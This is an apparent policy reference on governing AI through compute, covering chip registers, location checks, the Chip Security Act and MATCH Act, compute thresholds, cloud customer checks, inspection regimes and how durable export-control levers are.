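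## Which levers do not depend on a shortage?

Several levers besides denying China finished AI chips can outlast a shortage. Chip registers, location checks and obligations on cloud companies leave the chips on sale but let a government see or limit how people use them. These would all work in a glut, but would weaken if a maker outside the regulator's reach sold comparable chips. Laws on AI developers depend mainly on where the developers are, and international agreements depend on which states join.

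### Registers of AI chips

A chip register gives each AI chip a unique number at the factory and records every change of owner or location until someone scraps it. Ansari, whose April 2026 taxonomy rates 20 hardware-level mechanisms by readiness, compares a register to the accounts that nuclear inspectors keep of uranium. Building one would take engineering work but no fundamental research. The arithmetic is simple:

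Missing chips = chips made − chips in known data centers − chips in stock − chips scrapped

The number of missing chips matters more than the percentage. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, estimates that training a frontier model takes 10,000 to 100,000 chips. The hypothetical figures below assume that a register loses track of 1 percent of the chips it covers.

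| Situation | Chips made under the register | Chips made outside it | Chips nobody is tracking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortage | 10 million | 0 | 100,000 |
| Plenty | 20 million | 0 | 200,000 |
| Plenty, with a new maker outside | 20 million | 1 million | 1.2 million |

When production doubles, the number of untracked chips doubles too, but better record-keeping could offset that increase. The new maker produces less than 5 percent of world output, yet its chips make the number of untracked chips six times as large, and no improvement in the register would prevent this.

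A chip register is practical today because few factories would have to report. As of 2023, fewer than two dozen plants made chips more advanced than 14 nanometres. But a register imposed by Washington alone would already fail to cover Huawei's processors, so a complete one would need Beijing's cooperation.

Barnett expects tracking new production to be considerably easier than finding chips already delivered. If the world's stock of AI computing power tripled every year, the chips delivered before a register began would make up a third of the stock after one year and 4 percent after three. But those chips would still exist, and better algorithms would let their owners do more with them.

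### Checking where a chip is

A register records where a chip should be. To check where it is, a server at a known place can send the chip a coded challenge, which the chip answers using a secret key stored in its hardware. The server times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so

Greatest possible distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

If a chip's reply arrives 2 milliseconds after a server's request, the chip is at most 300 kilometres away, and using several servers can narrow down the area. Ansari cites an estimate that a worldwide system with a few dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. Nvidia's H100 already has protected hardware that could sign the replies.

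Delays in real networks make the result less precise. According to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best. That is enough to tell Malaysia from mainland China, but officials would still have to visit the area to find the building.

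Location checks do not depend on a chip shortage, but they require a chip maker willing to build them in and an owner who keeps them running. Barnett therefore wants the checks to be always on, so that a chip works only if its location can be verified.

### The Chip Security Act

Congress is close to requiring some version of these checks. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require exporters of advanced AI chips to use a mechanism that shows whether someone has diverted the chips to a prohibited destination. The Commerce Department would choose the mechanism. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists facility inspections, company attestations and location signals from the chips as options.

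The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a slower version in March 2026. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, a blog post by a writer with no legal background, compares it with the original:

| Requirement | May 2025 version | March 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Basic mechanism for exported chips | Within 180 days | Within 1 year |
| Rule on reporting failed checks and tampering | Within 180 days | Within 1 year |
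| Assessment of stronger mechanisms | Within 1 year | Within 2 years |
| Stronger mechanisms, if judged appropriate | Mandatory | Optional, up to 2 years after the assessment |

If the act became law in December 2026 with these deadlines, the basic checks would be due by December 2027, and stronger ones might not arrive until the end of 2030. By then the chip shortage may be over. The Commerce Department could move faster, since the deadlines are upper limits.

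Rehman also objects that the bill describes site audits only as "periodic", when nuclear inspectors can arrive at short notice. The bill would allow but not require the department to record the location and user of every exported advanced chip. That record would not include chips in American data centers.

The industry has disputed whether the checks are feasible. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called them "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could do it. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to questions about his account.

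Nvidia's conduct has since made Foster's account more believable. On 30 November the company said it would require neoclouds (newer firms that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, according to Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026). The software judges location from server data and signal delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026), and covers more than 100,000 chips. That is about an eighth of the H100s and H200s Nvidia sold in a single quarter of 2024. Nvidia had not given a start date for the requirement.

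The act's best chance of passing is as part of the annual defense bill. When senators moved in July to attach it and two other export-control measures to the bill, Beijing called the measures a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed the measures for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that Scott's approval was the last the negotiators needed. They had also softened the MATCH Act, so that ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines in China, rather than being banned from servicing them. Congress still had to vote on the final text.

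If it passes, the Chip Security Act will apply equally to every seller of American chips, so buyers could not avoid tracking by switching between American brands. A good Chinese processor without tracking would give them an alternative.

### Meters and licences inside the chip

A chip could also measure its own use. Ansari describes a design that spreads 10,000 small security blocks across the chip, each with an allowance that shrinks as the chip computes. At 40,000 transistors each, the blocks would add up to half a percent of the 80 billion transistors in an H100. In a related scheme, a chip slows to 1 percent of its normal speed when its licence expires. Regulators could use such features to limit chips sold years earlier, even if new chips were plentiful.

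No working prototype of a metered chip exists. The H100's protected computing mode does not yet cover jobs that run on several chips, and frontier training uses thousands. The estimate reported earlier allows up to four years for development and four more for the chips to spread. That is five and a half to eight years in total, so counting from April 2026, metered chips would be common between late 2031 and early 2034. Chinese firms may have enough domestic memory to make AI processors in quantity several years before then, and their government would decide whether those processors had meters.

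### Duties on cloud companies

Many developers rent their chips, so a government can regulate the companies that rent them out. Under a know-your-customer rule, borrowed from banking, a cloud company must find out who a customer is, who owns it and why it wants the computing. Cloud companies already record the type of chip, the hours used and the network traffic for billing. Under one proposal, they would add up each customer's chip-hours and warn officials as the total approaches a limit, without reading any code or data.

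Software can use the same records to guess what a customer is doing. In tests on cooperative users, it identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy. If a cloud company ran 10,000 large jobs, of which 500 were AI training, and the software were right 95 percent of the time about both kinds, it would flag 475 training jobs and 475 other jobs. Half the flags would be wrong, which is tolerable if a flag leads to a question but not if it leads to a shutdown. The software also cannot determine whether a training run is dangerous.

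A 2023 American executive order required cloud companies to identify foreign customers, but the Trump administration revoked it in January 2025. The remote-access rule mentioned earlier imposes a narrower duty, which took effect on 19 November 2026. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, a data center now needs an American licence to use advanced chips to provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. The rule also covers companies whose ultimate parent is based in one of those countries, so the operator has to find out who owns its customers.

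The same rule requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many sales to American-owned companies. BIS cited the risk of diversion.

Plentiful chips would weaken cloud checks somewhat, because developers who now have to rent could buy their own. Barnett suggests restricting direct purchases by small buyers and steering them to the cloud. That would also make inspection far easier. In a country with 5 million AI chips, inspectors would have 100 sites to visit if the average data center held 50,000 chips, but 10,000 sites if it held 500. The policy would burden universities and small companies that have good reasons to own their hardware, and it would give the three largest cloud companies even more of the market.

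The American rule on remote access would also no longer constrain a foreign data center that used only competitive processors made without American technology.

### How fast does a compute threshold age?

A training-compute threshold applies a rule to any model whose training takes more than a set number of arithmetic operations. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk. Its developer must then assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. If an H100 does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 10,000 of them would reach the threshold in about 29 days.

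A threshold does not need scarce chips. If chips become cheap, more developers will cross it and the regulator will have more cases. The greater problem is that developers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less computing. Barnett cites estimates that the computing needed falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. If a dangerous model now needs m times the threshold, and the requirement falls by a factor of a each year, the threshold stops covering that model after

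T = ln(m) ÷ ln(a) years

| Computing needed now, compared with the threshold | At 3 times a year | At 60 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 2.1 years | 7 months |
| 100 times | 4.2 years | 1.1 years |
| 1,000 times | 6.3 years | 1.7 years |
| 100,000 times | 10.5 years | 2.8 years |

The last row also gives the time until a training run that now takes 100,000 chips would take only one of the same kind. Barnett thinks governing AI through computing power would probably become infeasible if one consumer graphics chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model.

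The range is so wide that it supports very different policies. At the low end, a regulator who reviews a threshold every two years would find it nine times too high at each review, which a safety margin could allow for. At the high end, the threshold would be 3,600 times too high, and no ordinary rule-making process could keep up. Past rates also may not continue, and an average rate can hide sudden jumps.

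Lowering the threshold also catches more harmless work each time. In the 1990s officials had to keep raising their limits on computers as ordinary machines improved. A threshold for AI may have to rise or fall, depending on its purpose. The largest training runs have doubled in size about every six months, and one group that Ansari cites wants the European threshold raised to 10²⁶ so that it still covers only the largest models. The threshold for a ban meant to prevent a particular dangerous capability would have to fall over time. The AI Act allows updates but has no automatic formula for them.

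Thresholds also rely on developers to report their own figures, since neither the European Union nor the United States has built an independent way to check them. The thresholds count only the computing used in training, so the count leaves out the computing used to answer questions, even though some models become more capable when they run for longer on each one.

### Duties on developers

A law can also regulate the developer directly. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, outlined legislation for the leading AI companies. They would have to assess risks, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators inside their offices. The government could block risky training, and a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

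All of this requires a company within reach of the law and tests good enough to show when training is risky, regardless of who makes the chips. Barnett doubts the tests are good enough, because benchmarks often miss important abilities and nobody can reliably translate a score into a level of risk. To give officials more information, Barnett recommends mandatory reports on capabilities, incidents and chip stockpiles, legal protection for whistleblowers, and possibly resident inspectors like those the Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps at American power plants.

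To enforce a ban on a training run, the government must first detect the run, and chip records would still help with that. As a last resort, it could cut the site's power if a legislature extended existing curtailment rights beyond grid emergencies.

Such a law would lose much of its value if companies abroad could build equally dangerous models without restriction. Over the 90-day waiting period, the computing that a rival abroad needs to match a given model would fall by about 24 percent at Barnett's low estimate and 64 percent at the high one. A company with a long lead could wait and still be ahead, but one with a lead of a few months might not.

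David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Large companies can benefit from rules that smaller competitors cannot afford to follow. The criticism is weaker for rules that apply only to the leading companies, although those companies would have the most influence over how officials design the tests.

### An international agreement with inspection

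Barnett assumes a much stricter regime, in which states agree to stop training above a fixed amount of computing. Its main parts are:

- States ban training runs above the threshold.
- They move every group of AI chips above a certain size into monitored data centers.
- Monitoring equipment checks that nobody uses those chips for banned training or tampers with them.
- States track chip production so that new chips go only to monitored sites.
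- They restrict research that would defeat the threshold, such as work on more efficient general-purpose AI.
- Each state applies these rules at home and lets the others verify that it does.

Barnett would let people keep using existing AI systems and restrict training instead, because training a frontier model takes many chips, while running it takes only a few. Once a catastrophically dangerous model existed, governments would have to watch even small clusters of chips. Ordering its deletion would not be enough, because the developer could not prove to other states that no copy remained.

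Ansari judges that data centers can be inspected now, but inspections take a lot of labor and show only what is happening on the day of the visit. The most demanding level, with short-notice visits, tests of sample chips and continuous monitoring, is not ready. Barnett suggests that if states did not trust the monitoring, they could switch the chips off and let inspectors from rival states confirm that they are off, but they would lose the use of existing AI.

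An agreement of this kind does not depend on a shortage or a single chip supplier, but it requires the consent of key states, above all the United States and China. Barnett concedes that leaders are unlikely to accept such inspections today. The best precedent is the START nuclear treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union let each other inspect sensitive sites despite deep distrust. Military data centers would be especially hard to inspect, since a state would have to show that it had no secret chips there without revealing what else was at the site.

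### How governments could lose the option

Barnett identifies 15 ways in which governments could lose the ability to impose such restraint, in four groups, and judges how easily they could reverse each one:

| Group | Reversible | Difficult to reverse | Almost impossible to reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | States stop trusting chip monitoring | States lose track of existing chips; states lose track of new production | None |
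| Training thresholds | None | Training across many small sites; limits on research fail | Better algorithms; new methods, including models that gain ability by running longer |
| Dangerous models | None | None | Someone develops one; someone releases one; a model that can spread by itself gets out |
| Politics | AI companies gain influence; states refuse inspection; threats of enforcement lack credibility | Society comes to depend on AI; geopolitical changes | None |

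Only four of the 15 are reversible, and three of those are political. Voters can replace a government that refuses inspections, but a better algorithm can't be withdrawn once researchers know it. Barnett based the ratings on his own judgment and gave no probabilities, so the table is more useful for deciding what to protect first than for estimating how much time is left.

The pathways also reinforce one another. Losing track of chips does more harm if better algorithms have made small clusters dangerous, and states that cannot count each other's chips are less likely to reach any agreement. Barnett argues that governments should act early because nobody will recognize a point of no return until after it has passed. He wants them to start by locating existing chips, developing monitoring, following AI capabilities and beginning talks between the United States and China.

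That is a reasonable argument for measures that impose little burden, such as a register. It is a weaker argument for limiting research or who may own chips, because if it is uncertain when restraint becomes impossible, it is also uncertain whether those sacrifices would come in time.

### Should governments keep chipmaking concentrated?

Barnett calls the concentrated chip supply chain "a governance asset" and recommends using export controls on chipmaking equipment to preserve it, at a minimum by allowing exports only to places likely to cooperate with a future inspection regime. New TSMC plants would not be an obstacle, since they could report to the same register as the old ones.

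Ansari agrees that chip-based levers depend on concentrated supply but doubts that the concentration will last. In 2023, only TSMC, Samsung and Intel made the most advanced logic chips. The experts Ansari cites disagree about China. One says China is generations behind in key areas such as EUV lithography, while another reports that Chinese chips are approaching recent Western designs. Both can be right, because China's chip designs are more advanced than its chip production.

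Equipment controls can also speed up the search for substitutes, but this risk is smallest for EUV machines. Barnett's advice is therefore soundest for these machines, and following it could keep the number of advanced chipmakers small into the late 2030s.

A new chipmaker weakens the levers only if its government doesn't take part in them. If a Chinese chipmaker reported its output to a shared register, inspectors would have some more work, but the register would have no gap. Equipment controls make that cooperation harder to get, because Beijing has little reason to join a register run by governments that are trying to hold back its factories. A government that wants both the controls and China's cooperation would probably have to relax the controls somewhat in exchange for inspections.

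### Privacy, security, cost and power

Customers have good reason to worry about privacy, since records of computing use can reveal a company's plans. A register or a location check exposes much less, because neither shows what work a chip is doing. Engineers hope that protected hardware could check the work itself by confirming one fact, such as that a total is below the legal limit, while keeping the model and data secret. This is not yet possible for large training runs. Ansari thinks some conflict between privacy and verification will always remain.

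Security is a harder problem because the owner of a chip has physical access to it and may have a government's resources. Ansari argues that security is good enough if cheating costs a commercial buyer more than complying and if tampering by a state leaves traces that inspectors can find. This is roughly the standard that nuclear inspectors work to. Remote switches add another risk, since an attacker who gained control of them could disable useful computers. Location checks can work without such a switch.

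The burden varies greatly by measure. Servers for timing signals are cheap, and the security blocks would take up little of the chip. Stronger designs would route all of a chip's traffic through a separate processor, and nobody has published how much that would slow the chip down. While chips are scarce, sellers can pass the added costs on to customers. In a glut, they would lobby harder against the measures, especially if a foreign competitor did not have to adopt them.

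The most serious objection to these levers is that they would concentrate power. If Washington could slow or disable chips anywhere in the world, every country that imported them would depend on its goodwill. One proposal would require approval from all or most of a group of governments before anyone could use such a switch, but no one has worked out the details. The International Atomic Energy Agency can report that a country has broken the rules, but it cannot turn off a reactor. Registers and location checks could work the same way, leaving the response to governments. That would make them easier for other countries to accept but slower to stop a violation.

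## How can a regulator choose a lever that will last?

A lever is likely to last if it depends on exclusive supply of something that took decades to master, if buyers need it repeatedly, and if every state that holds the supply supports the control. The lithography controls come closest to meeting these conditions, and limits on grid connections are furthest from doing so. A lever that will fail within two years can still be worth using if the government builds something lasting in the meantime.

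### Six questions about a lever

The procedure below is this reference's own synthesis of the cases in earlier sections. No government is known to use it.

1. Does the lever rest on a shortage or on exclusive supply? If it rests on a shortage, the suppliers decide when it ends.
2. How long did the present supplier take to master the product? The answer gives a first estimate of how long a competitor will need. A follower may be faster, as South Korean firms were with hydrogen fluoride, because they nearly knew how to make it already.
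3. Does the buyer need the product repeatedly? Buyers of reactor fuel had to keep coming back, but a factory that already has its machines can keep producing after a ban on new ones.
4. Will the states that hold the supply stay together? If one of them refuses an order and another accepts it, the control only moves the sale.
5. Can officials observe compliance? They could follow a few supercomputers in the 1990s, but not tens of thousands of workstations.
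6. What will remain when the lever lapses? Inspections outlived the American monopoly on reactor fuel. Japan's control on hydrogen fluoride left behind a competitor.

The answers do not add up to a score, because one failure can be enough to end a control:

Life of a lever = the shorter of (years until relief, years the supplying states stay together)

Suppose a rival needs ten years to copy a machine, and each year there is a 10 percent chance that one of the supplying states drops out. The chance that all of them stay in for ten years is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent, so the control would be more likely to end because a state dropped out than because the rival copied the machine.

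### Why market share is a poor guide

In *Rethinking Export Controls*, Dallas objects to the common practice of measuring leverage by market share. American firms or technology account for over 90 percent of the market for chip design software, and American firms sell about 90 percent of several types of deposition machine. If market share measured leverage, losing either product should have hurt about equally. But Huawei's revenue fell by 29 percent in 2021 after it had depended on the software, while SMIC, which depended on the machines, more than doubled its quarterly revenue, from 5.8 billion yuan in the third quarter of 2019 to 13 billion yuan in the third quarter of 2022.

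Dallas attributes the difference to how suppliers deliver the two products. Design software comes on short licences that the seller can withdraw at once. Pirated copies are not much use, because foundries update the manufacturing data in the software, sometimes monthly, and check the licence when they do. But a deposition machine stays in the factory after a ban. SMIC used the machines it already had to make more advanced chips at low yields, and Chinese companies that could no longer order abroad became its customers.

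Two companies are weak evidence, and other factors affected both. Huawei also lost access to TSMC's factories and Google's phone apps, while SMIC had state support and benefited from a worldwide chip shortage. It is also unclear whether the faster lever was the more lasting one, because Dallas expected Huawei to recover by moving into cloud computing and other software-heavy businesses but thought SMIC would reach a dead end at 5 nanometres. The comparison still shows why a regulator should ask about recurring need separately from market share.

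Dallas also warns of "mirage" chokepoints, where one country dominates the supply of a product that the target can do without. Huawei might redesign its phone network equipment to use 28-nanometre chips instead of 14-nanometre ones. Chinese developers could train models in data centers abroad, or build on RISC-V, a free and open standard for processor design. American officials closed part of the data center route with the remote-access rule of November 2026, about two years after Dallas described it. A regulator therefore has to check both who sells the product and whether the target needs it to reach its goal.

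### Five levers compared

| Question | Packaging checkpoints | HBM control | Lithography controls | Grid connection limits | Chip registers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortage or exclusive supply? | Exclusive supply of advanced dies | Exclusive supply | Exclusive supply | Shortage, plus legal power | Exclusive supply of advanced chips |
| Time to master the product | Decades, for the dies | About 10 years from the first HBM to HBM3E | 27 to 30 years for DUV, 23 for EUV | Many firms already can | Decades, for the chips |
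| Recurring need? | Yes, for each new chip | Yes, for each new processor | Often for parts and service, rarely for machines | One connection, then constant supply | Yes, for each new chip |
| States needed | US, Taiwan, South Korea | US, South Korea | US, Netherlands, Japan, Germany | None abroad | US, Taiwan, South Korea; China for a full count |
| Can officials see compliance? | Yes, at approved firms | Partly; some stacks get through | Yes for machines, less for parts | Yes, above the size threshold | Partly; chips can go missing |
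| What remains? | Lists of approved firms | Little | A smaller Chinese fleet | Load records, remote switches | Records of where chips went |
| Likely life | Into the 2030s | To about 2028 for quantity, longer for quality | Mid-2030s for DUV, late 2030s or later for EUV | Until the grid catches up | While all large chipmakers take part |

Packaging checkpoints should last as long as chip designers want dies from TSMC or another foundry that the US can regulate. They already don't cover the processors that SMIC makes for Huawei. If SMIC could produce chips in volume with good yields on its current machines, other Chinese designers could avoid the checkpoints too, well before China could make its own lithography machines.

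How long the HBM control lasts depends mostly on CXMT's yield. At a 50 percent yield, the wafers CXMT has planned would largely remove the limit on quantity. If the yield stayed near 25 percent and CXMT kept most of its wafers for ordinary memory, the control could hold into the 2030s.

The lithography controls do best on every technical question, so their weak point is the coalition. On 30 November 2026, Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch opposition to the MATCH Act, according to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026), which relayed a POLITICO report. Germany's position matters most because Zeiss and Trumpf, two of ASML's key suppliers, are German. The European trade commissioner said controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed", but also offered closer coordination.

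That looks more like opposition to American compulsion than to the controls themselves. ChinaTalk adds that European governments in 1982 saw the Soviet pipeline as vital to their energy supply, whereas a ban on sales to China threatens particular companies. If that reading is wrong and the Netherlands stops enforcing its rules, the lithography controls could fail within months, no matter how hard the machines are to copy.

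Grid connection limits are a poor choice for a lasting lever because they work mainly because construction is slow. A legal ceiling on the total power that data centers may use would be a better choice, though companies could still build abroad.

A chip register can keep working during a chip glut and leaves useful records even if it later fails. This assessment assumes that Chinese production outside the register stays small or that China joins. If neither happens, the register will still help track American chips but will cover a smaller share of the world's computing each year.

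### What is a delay worth?

The delay a rule causes is often shorter than the time the rule is in force. Because of stockpiles, the December 2024 control on HBM probably had no strong effect until 2026. If Chinese makers can supply enough HBM in 2028, the control will have had a strong effect for about two of its more than three years. Sellers and inspectors bear the costs for the whole period.

A simple way to value a delay is

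Net value = d × (b − c) + R − L

Here d is the length of the delay in years, b is the yearly benefit of keeping the rival behind, and c is the yearly cost. R is the lasting value of anything the government builds during the delay, minus what it costs to build. L is the lasting loss, such as the loss from a foreign competitor that the control helped to create.

In an example with invented figures, a control delays a rival by two years. The delay is worth $3 billion a year and costs $4 billion a year, and the control leaves behind a competitor that later costs the country's firms $3 billion. During the delay, the government could spend $2 billion to set up a chip register, which would then prevent $1 billion in losses a year for ten years.

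| Billions of dollars (invented) | Nothing built | Register built |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit of the delay | +6 | +6 |
| Cost of the control | −8 | −8 |
| Lasting loss to a competitor | −3 | −3 |
| Cost of the register | 0 | −2 |
| Later benefit of the register | 0 | +10 |
| Net value | −5 | +3 |

The delay loses money unless the government uses it to build the register, and the register also has to work. If p is the chance that it works, the net value is 10p − 7, so the plan is worthwhile only if p is above 70 percent. If the danger were more urgent and keeping the rival behind were worth $6 billion a year, the delay would be worth $1 billion even if the government built nothing.

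Nobody can put reliable dollar figures on most of these quantities, but the calculation still helps distinguish people who think the next two years are unusually important from those who expect officials to use the time well. A government that believes neither has little reason to adopt a control that brings only a short delay.

A short-lived lever is also worth using when it is needed only briefly. For example, Amodei's proposed waiting period of 60 to 90 days would not require a control that lasts until 2035. A government can also trade away a lever that is about to lapse, since it gives up little and the other side gains earlier access. China has the same reason to use its hold over rare earths soon.

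### What to secure while the lever works

Anything the government wants to build has to be ready before the lever lapses. The March 2026 version of the Chip Security Act would require basic location checks within a year of becoming law, which would fit inside a two-year delay, but chips with built-in meters would come years too late.

Barnett wants governments to pay for work on chip monitoring now, through their own laboratories, grants or requirements on chipmakers. The monitoring devices have to withstand attack by a state, and inspectors or tamper-proof cameras could back them up. Barnett also suggests that the United States and China exchange the locations of their major AI data centers. This would test whether the two governments can cooperate on something modest, and it would give later inspectors a list to start from.

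The history of reactor fuel suggests making lasting duties a condition of supply. The United States required safeguards agreements from its customers while they had no other supplier. An export licence for AI chips could similarly require the buyer to report where the chips are for as long as they are in use. The seller can enforce that duty only while the buyer wants more chips, so it would be more likely to last in an agreement with the buyer's government.

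A regulator can also use a shortage to secure commitments that outlast it. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, calls it "eminently achievable" for the federal government to relax permitting for large data centers that meet strict cybersecurity requirements. Developers would accept the requirements to save time, and the better security would remain once permits were easy to get.

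### Expiry dates, reviews and triggers

The MATCH Act shows how a legislature can write these questions into a rule. As introduced in the House, U.S. Congress' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026) contains all four of the usual devices. Negotiators have since softened its servicing clause, and the final text may differ in other ways.

| Device | Clause in the bill as introduced |
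|---|---|
| Expiry date | The act ends five years after it becomes law |
| Scheduled review | Officials list the controlled equipment and factories within 60 days, then every year |
| Test of availability | Covers tools that no country of concern makes in high volume and at a quality comparable to the market leader's |
| Trigger | American controls extend to allies' exports after 150 days unless the allies have matched them |

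The act's five-year limit is hard to reconcile with ChinaTalk's description of its controls as "almost immutable". If the act became law at the start of 2027, it would end at the start of 2032. Low and colleagues forecast that date as the earliest for Chinese immersion machines in volume production, and most of their estimates fall later. The Commerce Department could keep the controls under its existing powers, but Congress would have to act again to require them.

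The availability test has a more serious flaw. Officials would have to judge tools by what China could make on the day the act became law. On a literal reading, a tool that Chinese firms mastered in 2028 would stay on the list until the act expired, whatever the yearly reviews found. The bill also lists some tools by name, including those that etch through-silicon vias for HBM, though Zakaria found two Chinese firms already advertising such machines. *Ricketts, Kim to Introduce MATCH Act* (2026), from Senator Pete Ricketts's office, describes the target as tools that adversaries "cannot build themselves". Judging availability as of each review would fit that aim better, and would work much like the test Goodman and colleagues proposed for computers.

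Once the target makes the product in volume, regulators have a commercial reason to lift the control, because the ban then mainly protects the new producer from foreign competition. However, Beijing's quota for domestic equipment would limit how much business foreign toolmakers could win back.

The 150-day trigger, which officials can extend once by up to 90 days, gives allies time to change their laws. It also gives Chinese factories time to stockpile, as Chinese companies did before the HBM control. If the act became law on 1 January 2027, the deadline would fall at the end of May, about 14 months after the bill's introduction, or at the end of August with the full extension. The bill requires officials who use the extension to report what they have done to prevent stockpiling, but it has no equivalent requirement for the first 150 days.

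A trigger can also work in the other direction. Once an ally has matched the controls, officials may lift the American controls on that ally's exports. If they later find that the ally has weakened its rules, they must restore the American controls within 60 days. The ally therefore knows in advance that it can gain an exemption by cooperating and will lose it if it stops.

### Ending a rule too late or too early

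If a government keeps a rule after it has stopped being useful, sellers lose business and inspectors spend time on products that no longer matter, as happened with American computer exports by 2002. Ending a rule too early lets the target buy goods that it can keep using even after the government restores the rule.

The harm from the second mistake depends on how long the product lasts. If imports matched their 2021 to 2024 average, a one-year lapse in the control would add about 13 percent to the stock of DUV machines that Chinese factories rely on for advanced chips. Those new machines could run for many years after the control returned. A shipment of AI chips, by contrast, would lose much of its value within a few years.

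Controls on chips can therefore expire automatically unless officials renew them, while controls on lithography machines should continue until officials decide to end them. Officials should have to publish their decision on the machines by a fixed date, because reviews without firm deadlines drag on, as the old foreign availability cases did.

A control written into statute is harder to drop by accident, and also harder to trade for concessions. ChinaTalk counts the second effect as an advantage, because American negotiators can tell Beijing that the matter is up to Congress. It compares the act to the Taiwan Relations Act of 1979, which kept arms sales to Taiwan out of President Carter's dealings with China. But a president who cannot relax the equipment controls also cannot offer to relax them in return for inspections. Congress could solve this by allowing specified controls to end if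 China accepted specified inspections, but the House bill as introduced has no such clause.

### Narrow lists, broad denial or a sliding scale

Supporters of broad denial argue that narrow lists leave gaps that companies quickly find. The bill before the U.S. Congress would therefore cover foreign-made goods with any controlled American content, and factories that certain Chinese companies have "ever" owned or controlled. This would close the loophole for new subsidiaries, but the rule would still apply to a factory after its sale to an unrelated owner. It would also give allies many more exports to argue about, and CoCom worked better when its list was short.

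According to ChinaTalk, the choice depends on whether keeping the largest possible lead over China is critical to American security, and anyone who believes it is should accept the friction with allies. This reasoning is fair but incomplete, because a broad list can also reduce the lead if it drives away the states whose cooperation the most important controls need.

Triolo, a partner at a business advisory firm, makes the fullest case for a narrower list in *Rethinking the “Small Yard, High Fence” Framework*, an essay for the Asia Society. The title refers to the Biden administration's promise to guard a few technologies closely. Triolo argues that the list grew because officials never defined "advanced" well. In October 2022 they set the threshold for logic chips at 16 and 14 nanometres, when leading manufacturers were already at 7 and 5. They then changed the limits on AI processors in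 2023, and in 2025 required licences for chips that the revised limits had allowed.

Triolo proposes a sliding scale that raises the permitted performance as the frontier advances. Officials would review the scale regularly with a standing panel of industry experts. Companies could then plan their products, and inspectors could stop tracking old chips. The panel would know the technology far better than most officials, but some of its members would be selling the controlled products.

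A sliding scale can preserve a lead in chip quality. Suppose the best chip doubles in speed every two years and China may buy chips four years behind. China's chips will always be a quarter as fast as the best, but a buyer could make up for that by using four times as many, and China has the electricity to run them. The scale therefore also needs a limit on quantity. Even then, it can't keep a particular dangerous capability out of reach for long, because any chip banned today becomes legal within four years.

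Where the scale starts matters just as much. Triolo suggests defining the cutting edge as Nvidia's Rubin generation or its successor, Feynman. Feynman is due in 2028, so a threshold set there now would restrict nothing Nvidia currently sells. For manufacturing, Triolo suggests 3 or 2 nanometres, but a threshold just beyond what SMIC can make in volume would be closer to 5.

Triolo would also lift every control on memory. He argues that memory factories don't need the most advanced lithography, and that when they lose foreign tools, Chinese toolmakers gain experience supplying them and can then improve their tools for logic chips too. The studies of Chinese suppliers described earlier give this argument some support, but it is stronger for flash storage and ordinary DRAM than for HBM. If Samsung could sell HBM to Huawei again, Huawei would immediately gain the part that most limits its output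 of AI processors.

### Doing without chokepoints

Ball doubts that governments should rely on chokepoints at all. Ball thinks the export controls have worked "reasonably well" so far, but they push China to build its own supply, and officials widen the rules each time a gap appears. Within about two years, the controls grew from a narrow list of products for China into a plan to regulate AI chips in every country. Ball calls an independent Chinese supply inevitable and expects the controls to stop working as a tool of foreign policy once it exists. Monitoring features inside chips would give China more reason to build that supply, and Ball thinks they would amount to a security hole required by law.

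Whether the controls are worthwhile depends on when China can make the product itself, which the word "inevitable" leaves out. A Chinese EUV machine in 2040 would end the chokepoint, but governments would have had more than a decade to use it. Ball's objection is much more persuasive for products that China may soon make well, such as HBM.

To govern AI domestically, Ball would regulate the companies that build the most advanced models. Thresholds based on a model's characteristics go out of date quickly, and many missed the first "reasoning" models, which gained much of their ability from a later stage of training. A company is easier to identify and changes less often. Under Ball's plan, developers could choose to have a government-licensed private body certify their safety practices. In return, they would be protected from lawsuits over harm caused by customers who misuse their models.

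This approach does well on the first two questions because it needs neither scarce chips nor a dominant supplier. But it works only if developers value the legal protection enough to join. It also reaches only companies subject to the country's courts, so a government worried about a foreign developer would still need an agreement with that developer's government or some control over what the developer can buy.
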